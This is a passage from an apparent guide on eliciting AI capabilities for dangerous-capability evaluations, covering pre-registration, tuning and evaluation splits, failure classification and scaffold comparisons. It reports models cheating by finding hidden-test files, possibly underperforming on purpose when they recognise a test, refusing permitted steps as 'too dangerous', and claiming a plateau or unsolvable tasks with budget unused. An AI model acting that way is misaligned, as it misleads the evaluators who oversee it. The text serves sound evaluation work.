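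Smaller settings, such as reasoning effort, sampling temperature and the number of runs per problem, also belong in the plan. A temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable results, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

### Splitting the tasks

The network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators use an exploratory set of two to five tasks to try things by hand and see how the model behaves. The tuning set contains 70–80% of the tasks and the evaluation set the remaining 20–30%. The university's 120 problems are divided into 4 for exploration, 88 for tuning and 28 for evaluation.

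Evaluators should split the problems at random, but keep closely related ones in the same set. If the tuning set includes finding the shortest route through a maze and the evaluation set includes finding the shortest route through a city, the method has in effect been tuned on the evaluation problem. Evaluators should also spread easy and hard problems evenly across the sets.

The split makes the final score less precise. If the model's true success rate is 20%, the standard error on 28 problems is

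√(0.20 × 0.80 / 28) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points.

On all 120 problems it would be 3.7 points. Under the registered rule, the laptops stay only if the model solves five or fewer of the 28 problems. Five successes give an upper confidence limit of about 34%, or 39% with the margin, while six give about 38%, or 43% with the margin, which is above the 40% pass mark. A model with a true success rate of 20%, half the pass mark, would solve six or more about half the time, and the university would then ban laptops because its test was too small.

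Moving 40 problems from tuning to evaluation would raise the chance of clearing such a model from about 50% to about 80%. That would leave 48 problems for tuning, which is probably enough for prompts and scaffolds, where most of the benefit comes from reading failed attempts. It may be too few for fine-tuning if the past papers are not enough on their own.

The network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. With 1,200 problems, the university could keep the same 4 and 88 and use the other 1,108 for evaluation, which would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. The absolute size of the evaluation set matters just as much, though the network does not mention this in the footnote. A developer with few tasks could follow the recommended percentages exactly and still get a final score too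 imprecise to support a decision.

Repeating runs on the same problems reduces uncertainty less than it seems to. If the model had a 20% chance of solving each problem, three runs per problem would reduce the standard error to 4.4 points. If it always solved a fifth of the problems and never solved the rest, three runs would give the same information as one. Most problem sets fall between these cases, so evaluators can use the tuning runs to estimate how much repeated runs would reduce the standard error.

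### When to stop

A simple stopping rule would end the search when three successive changes each add less than two points to the best score on the tuning set. It is easy to check and doesn't depend on how the score compares with 40%. But the standard error on 88 problems is 4.3 points at a success rate of 20%, more than twice the gain the rule is meant to detect.

Suppose the best configuration so far has a true success rate of 20% on such problems but has scored 25%, or 22 out of 88, by luck. A single configuration scores at least that high about 15% of the time, and the best of five equally good ones does so 56% of the time. The evaluators now try three changes, each of which would raise the true success rate by five points, to 25%. To show a gain of two points, a changed configuration has to solve 24 problems, and it falls short about 65% of the time. In more than a quarter of such cases,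 all three fall short and the search ends without adopting any of the improvements.

These figures treat every run as an independent sample, and the noise is usually smaller when all the configurations are tested on the same 88 problems. Noise can also prolong the search, because a change that does nothing has up to a 39% chance of appearing to add two points over a single run of the old configuration. That wastes money, but stopping too early can leave the score too low.

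A better rule for the exam would be:

> We will spend at least 120 staff hours, including the hours set aside for each technique. After that, we will stop when three successive changes, from at least two kinds of technique, each add less than two points on the tuning set. For every comparison, we will run the new configuration and the current best three times each, without reusing old scores. We will stop earlier only if the model is already clearly above 40%. If time or money runs out first, we will report the search as unfinished.

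Rerunning the current best configuration removes any advantage it had from a lucky earlier score. This rule misses a real gain of five points about 21% of the time, and misses three such gains in a row about 1% of the time. Each comparison takes 528 problem attempts. Reducing the standard error of a comparison to two points would take nine runs of each configuration, or 1,584 attempts.

Even then, three small measured gains are weak evidence that the true gains were small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses a stricter method from clinical trials called equivalence testing, in which researchers must show that a difference lies within a margin they chose beforehand. Evaluators with enough compute could require this before ending the search.

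When tuning ends, the evaluators should record the selected configuration in a second timestamped entry, and only then open the evaluation set. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* also proposes a two-part registration, because choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is only to predict well.

### Scoring and analysis

The exam evaluators count a problem as solved if the model's last submission passes the university's hidden tests. The model may run its code against the sample tests as often as its token budget allows, because a student could do the same. It would be wrong here to count a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed the hidden tests, since a student can't know which one to hand in.

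The plan needs a separate rule for refusals. If the model still declines some problems after the evaluators have tried to train it not to refuse, they should report two scores, one counting refusals as failures and one counting them as successes. Suppose it solves five of the 28 problems and refuses two. The score is then 18% or 25%, and the laptops can stay only if the lower figure is used. The plan has to state which figure will decide, and the higher one is the cautious choice. The same applies to answers that the scoring program cannot read, which may be correct but in the wrong format.

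A model can also cheat, for example by finding a file that contains the hidden tests. Under the exam plan, the evaluators remove the file and repeat the problem, because no such file will exist in the exam room. If they cannot fix the flaw, they report the result three ways, with cheating runs counted as failures, discarded, and counted as successes, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan should also commit them to searching the transcripts for cheating, including transcripts of successful runs, which people have less reason to read.

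When another language model grades the answers, the network wants evaluators to check its grades against human ones on a representative sample. It accepts that evaluators may need to revise the marking guide after seeing early answers. Revising it during tuning does no harm if they then freeze it. Human graders should not know which configuration produced an answer or how close the total is to the threshold.

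The exam plan's main analysis consists of one run of the frozen configuration on the 28 evaluation problems, the registered confidence limit and the registered margin. The evaluators can add other analyses, as long as the conclusion still depends on the main one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many defensible combinations of choices to show how much the result changes. Its main curve covers 18 combinations, including different ways of handling unreadable answers, and an exploratory one covers 384. The choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolds on safety.

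### Departures from the plan

Evaluators will have to depart from almost any plan. Carro and colleagues describe their registered plans as "not carved in stone" and let a team return to an earlier stage when the work shows a choice was wrong. The plan therefore needs rules for which departures evaluators can simply record and which require a new registration.

METR's principle is that evaluators may not use their discretion over excluding or repeating runs to lower the total score. Suppose the exam model solves seven of the 28 problems, and the evaluators repeat two of the successes because they look odd. The model fails both, so the score drops to five and the decision changes from banning laptops to allowing them. The new score is biased downward, even though each repeat may sound reasonable, because nobody repeated the 21 failures, some of which would have turned into successes. Under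 METR's principle, the score stays at seven. A rule set in the original plan, such as the one on cheating, can still lower the score, because applying it does not involve discretion.

The principle biases the score upwards. An evaluator who wanted a high score could exploit this, so it suits tests where the danger is underestimating the model. Evaluators should always report both the original and the repeated results.

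| Change | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| More hours, a new technique or a repaired bug during tuning | Log it and continue |
| A crash during the final run | Repeat every run that the crash affected, and log both results |
| Less than the minimum budget, or a planned technique left out | Register again before continuing, or report the search as unfinished |
| A different actor, threshold, scoring rule or main analysis | Register again before anyone sees evaluation results |
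| A different model version | Register again and repeat the final run |
| Further tuning after someone has seen evaluation results | Register again and obtain new evaluation problems |

The last change does the most harm because it uses up the evaluation set. The university has only 28 such problems, so an evaluator who looks at them too early may have no valid test left. A sensible precaution is to leave the set with someone who isn't working on elicitation.

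A log entry should give the date, the change, the reason, the effect on the score, and whether the person who decided on the change had seen any results. An entry for the exam might read: "14 March. Scaffold cut off long questions. Repaired it and repeated all 11 affected tuning problems. Solved 21 of 88, previously 18." The network also advises evaluators to label every run as debugging, tuning or final, and to record the model version, the provider and the exact code version. An auditor with the complete set of labelled runs can check that the evaluators did not run the final problems twice and report the result they preferred.

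### Who keeps the dated copy

In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, teams would submit the plan to a repository that timestamps it and may return comments. The university could publish its plan immediately, leaving out the problems it will use. But a plan for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might reveal which tasks the evaluators consider most dangerous and which jailbreaks they expect to work. AISI describes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold such details.

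Evaluators can prove the date of a secret plan by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single comma in the plan produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the plan from the string. A regulator who is later shown the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The evaluators should add random characters to the file before hashing it, or an outsider could work out a short plan by guessing its contents and testing each guess.

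According to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding application from someone building a tool for this purpose, the reporting scheme *Evaluation Cards* already mentions hashes of unpublished registrations, but its pre-registration field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The applicant has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* also calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

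Publishing a hash does not stop a developer from writing five plans, with budgets from two days to two months, publishing each hash in a different place, and later revealing only the plan that fits its result. To prevent this, one custodian has to receive every plan for a given model and keep a numbered list. The custodian also needs to hold the files, because evaluators who dislike their result could otherwise claim to have lost the plan. A regulator, a government institute or an independent auditor could be the custodian, but nobody has settled who should. An institute that runs its own tests of the same model would need a different custodian for its own plans.

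## Running the protocol and sorting the failures

Once a custodian holds the registered plan, the evaluators run a small pilot, improve the method on the tuning set, freeze it, use it once on the evaluation set, and read the transcripts before writing their report. Much of this work is finding out why runs failed, because some failures, such as those where the scaffold cut off half the question, are not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

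### The pilot

In the pilot, the exam evaluators check their set-up by giving the model their four exploratory problems. They confirm that the model receives the whole question and can run code, and that the scoring program accepts a known correct answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works. A bug found later would waste more attempts, since a single comparison on the tuning set takes 528.

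The evaluators also check that the logs are complete. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into the agent's input, its actions at each step, and the grader's input and decision. To check whether a model broke a rule, an evaluator needs a log that includes the rule.

### Reading the transcripts

Low scores can have causes that are visible only in the transcripts. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running each of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench 10 times with a generous token limit. The scores were unexpectedly low. In some low-scoring runs, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

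A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model read each transcript and place it in one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without open refusal, and persistent refusal. Its choices matched a researcher's hand labels on 99% of 400 transcripts.

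The researchers then noticed that some models had abandoned exercises by claiming they were unsolvable, and widened the definition of avoidance to include this. That choice is debatable, because a model that gives up on a hard exercise may have failed to find a solution rather than avoided the work. They also checked the new definition against the same labelled transcripts, whereas Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a definition against transcripts that weren't used to write it.

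A large test produces too many transcripts to read in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks with very mixed results, and cases where the model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. Evaluators can check a suspected cause of failure by counting how often it also occurs in successful runs. If tool errors are just as common in those runs, they probably didn't cause the failures.

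### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for deciding which failures to repair. Under these guidelines, evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions, use its tools and pursue a goal. They give it the best scaffold available, which at a minimum lets it reason in steps, use a command line and manage long tasks within its limited memory. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the strongest. They then sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

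| Kind of failure | Examples | During tuning | On the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Fix or patch all of them | Fix the cause and rerun, patch the run and continue it, or count it as a success |
| Real: has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of earlier information | Make a good-faith effort to fix them | Leave as failures |
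| Tradeoff: has an easy fix here that might do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to patch them | Leave as failures after a fix in tuning, or patch them if that was the decision |

Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. Failures caused by a model's habits are harder to classify, and METR suggests some tests. A spurious failure should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct it. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that training could probably correct, but one that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others is bad at judging difficulty, which is a real failure. Failing because the model doesn't know today's date is spurious, since one line in every prompt would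 fix it, while failing for lack of a hint that only one task needs is real.

During tuning, the evaluators fix the most important causes of failure, rerun the model and repeat. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after fixing the top five causes, provided no spurious failures remain. The exam plan could add this rule to its minimum of 120 hours. But how much the rule requires depends on how finely evaluators divide the causes. If they treat bad reasoning and bad planning as one cause, they have to fix more before they can stop.

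A third party can then review the work using the transcripts of the evaluation runs. Every failed run needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer checks that each failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluators had an acceptable reason for leaving it. An acceptable reason might be that the failure didn't appear during tuning, that they tried and failed to fix it, that their fix didn't carry over to the new tasks, or that it ranked below the top five.

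### How far to trust the categories

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet used them in a full evaluation, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups that respond to elicitation as expected.

METR came closer to such a test when it evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. The five most common types, led by bad reasoning and bad planning, made up about 74% of the total, so a team that addressed only those five would not have addressed about a quarter of the failures.

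Calling a failure spurious means predicting that it would be easy to fix. METR tried a fix on 10 failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the 10 then succeeded. In three of the other six, the model got stuck repeating the same action, a second fault that the fix had exposed.

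This is weak support for the categories. With 10 runs, the true success rate after the patch could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. METR chose the runs from tasks where it already expected spurious failures, and it reports no comparison with similar runs that got a second attempt without the patch. GPT-4o is also old now, and newer models probably have a different mix of failures.

METR also warns that the method may underestimate a model whose limitations are easy to fix but never appear as specific failures. Someone reading transcripts can see that a model misused a tool, but may miss that a different way of working would have made the whole task easier.

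### Forty runs with ten spurious failures

Suppose the exam evaluators had set aside 40 problems for evaluation instead of 28. They run the frozen method once on each, and the model solves 8 and fails 32. After reading the transcripts, they classify 10 of the failures as spurious. In five of these, the scaffold cut off the end of a long question. In three, the model submitted its program without running the sample tests, and in two, it stopped to wait for confirmation when nobody was there to give it. They fix these faults and rerun the 10 problems, and the model solves four.

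| Treatment of the 10 spurious failures | Successes | Score | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 8 of 40 | 20% | 33% |
| Discard them | 8 of 30 | 27% | 43% |
| Repair and rerun, with 4 successes | 12 of 40 | 30% | 44% |
| Count them all as successes | 18 of 40 | 45% | 59% |

The registered rule allows the laptops only if the upper limit plus the five-point margin is below 40%. The score as run passes, at 38%, but the other three don't. One success among the reruns would have been enough to ban the laptops, because 9 successes out of 40 give an upper limit of 36%, or 41% with the margin.

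METR's guidelines allow evaluators either to rerun spurious failures or to count them as successes, and here that choice changes the score by 15 points. The evaluators therefore have to state in the plan which score they will base their decision on. Reruns are more accurate, because a model that received only part of a question might have failed the full question too. Counting the failures as successes is faster and more cautious, and it may be the only option if the evaluators have lost access to the model.

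Reruns also give the model a second chance, which can raise the score even when the repair does nothing. If the model had a 20% chance of solving each of the 10 problems with or without the repair, it would solve at least one on the second attempt 89% of the time. The evaluators can check for this by rerunning 10 of the other 22 failures unchanged. If the model solves three or four of those as well, the repair probably made little difference.

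The 45% figure isn't an upper bound on what the model can do, because the evaluators may have missed some spurious failures and better elicitation might fix some of the real ones. If the model's 32 failures had split the same way as GPT-4o's, about 16 would have been spurious, and the cautious score would have been 24 out of 40, or 60%.

### Failures caused by the grader

Sometimes the model does the work correctly and the scoring program rejects it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company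 investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In 35.5% of all 138 problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

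If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the tests. The ceiling isn't exact, because OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen relevant material in training. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a parameter that the software's developers had added in a later release. Faulty tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, and a final percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

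Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Kirgis and colleagues list smaller cases. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty, for instance because the expected answer broke the airline's own policy. The benchmark's strictest score counts only tasks that an agent solves on every attempt. On this score, 13 agents averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, which implies that they averaged under 2% on the excluded tasks. The researchers had searched first among tasks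 that almost no agent could solve, so excluding the ones they flagged was likely to raise the score. The higher figure is a fair estimate only if the excluded tasks were faulty and the agents would have done as well on corrected versions as on the remaining tasks.

### Repairing runs without tuning on the evaluation set

METR lets evaluators repair spurious failures after they have seen the evaluation results, so that a bug is not counted as a lack of capability. The network says evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning and should use it only for the final reported result, so that they do not fit the method to the final problems.

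The difference in timing removes part of the conflict. METR's repairs come after tuning has ended, and the network expects evaluators to find bugs during a run and repeat the affected parts where necessary. The conflict remains when a repair also improves the method. Suppose the exam evaluators see that the model submitted some programs without testing them, and add a reminder to the prompt to test. METR would treat this as fixing a spurious failure. But the evaluators chose the reminder after seeing how the model failed on the evaluation problems, and it might help with many of those problems.

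The evaluators can satisfy both guides by writing rules before they open the evaluation set. The exam plan could say:

> Before the final run, we will list the kinds of failure that count as spurious, with examples from tuning. Two people who do not know the total score will classify each failed run. A repair may restore the conditions we intended, but may not add a new technique or a hint about a problem. We will report the score as run and the score after repair, and base our decision on the higher one. If we find a new kind of failure that might be spurious, we will report a third score that counts those failures as successes.

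Under these rules, the evaluators could restore the missing ends of the long questions. They could add the reminder to test programs only if the list of repairs already included it. If they thought of it afterwards, they would need new problems.

Written rules still leave room for judgement. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, and giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff. An exam model that tries one algorithm, fails a sample test and submits anyway with half its tokens unused fits both descriptions.

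People applying careful rules also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline and agreed with an earlier review by a team at Amazon on 41 of the 50 tasks. They also gave two language models a five-step procedure for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The models flagged 35 and 33 tasks as faulty, compared with 25 in the manual review, and agreed with that review on 72% and 80% of the tasks. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it is safer to treat disputed failures as spurious and publish the number of disputes, so that readers can see how much the score depends on them.

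### Warning signs

METR expects a model to solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, so many failures on easy tasks suggest a problem with the elicitation, even if nobody has found a specific fault. If a model can find the shortest route through a maze but fails to add up a list of numbers, it is probably formatting its answers incorrectly.

A large drop from the tuning set to the evaluation set can be a sign of overfitting, but it can also happen by chance. With 76 tuning problems, 40 evaluation problems and a true success rate of 25%, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so a fall from 30% to 20% could easily be chance. The evaluators should be more concerned if the drop is much larger, or if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests also testing a version fitted less closely to the tuning problems.

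Very uneven results on a single task are also worth investigating. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts. The instructions might have two reasonable interpretations, the scaffold might crash occasionally, or a lucky guess might earn a high score.

If a new model scores below an older one, the evaluators may have used a scaffold that suited the older model better. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a well-known reference model and checking that it scores about as expected. The new model may also simply be less capable. The exam model is small enough to run on a laptop and could well be worse than a larger model from the year before.

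A fault in how the model is run can also lower its score. The network mentions bugs in the software that runs the model, incorrectly formatted conversations and changes to a provider's settings. It considers the risk greatest when evaluators host the model themselves, as the exam evaluators do. They could rerun a few tuning problems just before the final run to check that nothing has changed.

A model may also behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, and the network wants them to report any alongside the score. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no remarks doesn't show that it was unaware.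 Such a model might deliberately underperform, and evaluators need other methods to detect that.

### The report, and what to do when time runs out

METR asks evaluators to read every evaluation run that scored less than full marks and describe why it failed. Their report lists each warning sign and explains whether it matters. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they consider their safety margin sufficient. The declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably bring large gains, and METR accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works. Ideally, a second team later tests the declaration by trying to beat the result.

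Evaluators cannot honestly make this declaration if they run out of time while their repairs are still raising the score. This happened to METR in 2024, when it tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Neither outperformed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. The models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended.

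METR's scores for o1-preview therefore could not support an inability argument, even though they were no higher than those of models already on the market. Under the exam plan, such a result would count as an unfinished search. If a decision cannot wait, the evaluators should base it on the score that counts every spurious failure as a success, and add an elicitation margin for the real failures they had no time to work on.

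## Measuring the gap by comparing elicitation methods

To choose an elicitation margin, evaluators need to know how far better methods could raise the score. In the basic experiment, they keep the model and tasks fixed, strengthen the elicitation in steps, and record how much each step adds to the score. If the published score came from an earlier step, the difference between that score and the top score measures part of the elicitation gap.

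The exam evaluators could run the laptop model on the same 88 tuning problems with a plain instruction, and then add a better prompt, a scaffold and fine-tuning in turn. Suppose it solves 19 problems with the scaffold and 24 after fine-tuning, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. If the two runs had used different problems, the standard error of that gain would be 6.5 points. Because they share the same problems, only those where the result changed add to the uncertainty. If fine-tuning gained eight problems and lost three, the standard error is

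√(8 + 3 − 5²/88) / 88 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 13, so even this more precise comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning helped. An unbiased estimate would also need fresh problems.

### METR's study of GPT-4

METR ran an early version of this experiment in 2024, using 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs, estimation problems and hard science questions. None of the tasks had been used to build the agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

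METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- **Basic:** the model can use a command line and Python, and writes its actions as plain text.
- **Chat:** the model uses OpenAI's chat format and calls its tools through a built-in function.
- **All tools:** the model can also edit files, browse the web, look at images and use tools for structured reasoning.
- **All tools with a reward model:** the model proposes eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picks the best.

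METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The model solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) before any post-training, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6). METR then improved the scaffold for the June version, which solved 38% (±6) with the most complex one. OpenAI's post-training had therefore added about 25 points, roughly the same gain as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. METR's scaffold improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

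Two scaffolds from other developers, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. An evaluator who picks a well-known scaffold without testing alternatives could easily underestimate what the model can do with a simple one.

METR gives reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks that suited agents of about this strength, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one task. This selection exaggerates the differences between such agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and the 25-point step too large.

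Other choices could have made the estimates too low. Few of the tasks were related to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for ordinary work, which may leave more room for easy gains on other kinds of tasks. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which limited the kind of training it could do. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.

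### Why a flat last step is weak evidence of a ceiling

METR took the small gain from the last step as some evidence that evaluators cannot easily make a competently trained model much more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The true gain may not have been small, however. If the two scores were independent, the uncertainty on the 8-point gain would be about 8.5 points either way, so a gain of 16 points would fit the data about as well as no gain. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks probably narrows this range somewhat.

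An average over many tasks can also hide a large gain on a few. An evaluator worried about software exploits would care far more about a gain like Naptime's on buffer overflows than about an average that includes estimation problems.

A flat step may also mean that the evaluators ran out of ideas. None of METR's scaffolds included training the model by reinforcement learning to reason at length before acting, which developers began to use in their products later in 2024. Techniques can also depend on one another. For example, a planner and a way to store its plan may each be useless without the other. Adding four techniques one at a time tests only five of the 16 possible combinations.

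Agents may also stop too early. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in a 2026 optimisation task, where it had to write a prompt that made another model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could request a limited number of ratings from the judge. When the limit was higher, it requested more ratings but used a smaller share of the number allowed.

Two changes together roughly doubled the agent's score. A new prompt said that high scores were achievable and suggested ways to keep searching. A new scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it tried to finish, and gave the copy its predecessor's notes. Just telling the agent to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it claimed to have reached a plateau or exhausted its options when, on average, more than half of its ratings were unused. An evaluator who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model had reached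 its limit.

Adding the sentence about high scores being achievable also raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. The results cover one kind of task and five hidden judges, and careful evaluators would probably have improved on the default starting set-up anyway. Still, the changes are easy enough to include in any elicitation plan.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because eight points may be easy to get on one and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If the model took C to train, and an unenhanced model would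 need C′ to match the enhanced one, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their conversions involves maths problems for which a model writes many solutions and a second model, the verifier, chooses one. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, rather than on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model trained with about 200 times more compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the improvement from the new verifier equals that from multiplying compute by

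200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the true gain were 6 or 10 points, the answer would be about 5 or 14. The straight line is also based on only two models.

For many other enhancements, Davidson and colleagues could set only a lower limit on the gain. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, even though a translator was among its tools.

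The survey covers fourteen enhancements in five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and better training data. Most of the enhancements whose benefit it could convert into an equivalent increase in training compute were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took all the figures from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own techniques.

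These estimates don't transfer to current models. Each applies to models of a particular size, and an enhancement can help a larger model more or less than a smaller one. Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of asking a model to reason step by step at about 9 on a maths benchmark with Google's PaLM models. With a newer family of models and different benchmarks, their usable estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2. Part of the difference arose because Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Current models learn to reason in steps and use tools during training, so many of the old enhancements are already part of the baseline.

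The unit also does not work for agents. A language model that cannot run commands will fail to repair a server however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ matches the enhanced model. Evaluators also cannot multiply the gains from several enhancements, since Davidson and colleagues suspect that each additional enhancement for the same task adds less.

### Scaffold comparisons on current models

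More recent comparisons give conflicting results on how much the choice of scaffold still matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some of the larger differences. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

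*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found much smaller differences. For each of two models, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference had a confidence interval that excluded zero. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with a scaffold that uses fewer tokens, even if that scaffold solved no more tasks in a single run.

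Some large differences are hard to tell from noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on simulated customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. Each scaffold ran once on 15 tasks, so GPT-4o completed four more tasks with the best scaffold than with the worst. Four equally good scaffolds could differ by that much by chance. But one scaffold came last with all three models tested, so some of the effect is probably real.

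Before comparing three scaffolds on GAIA, Starace registered the prediction that scaffolds matter less as models improve. The results supported this on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, the gap on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's most capable model in the test. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Dangerous-capability evaluations are more like the harder questions, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a more capable model needs a smaller margin.

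The best scaffold also depended on the model. One that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer improved the Anthropic models' scores on the harder questions, but gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 no clear advantage. Starace had planned to switch on the models' reasoning modes but left them off because of the cost, so even the scores with the best scaffold probably understated what these models could do.

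### Fine-tuning for the dangerous ability

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so comparing scaffolds is not enough. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two areas. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team with strong training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

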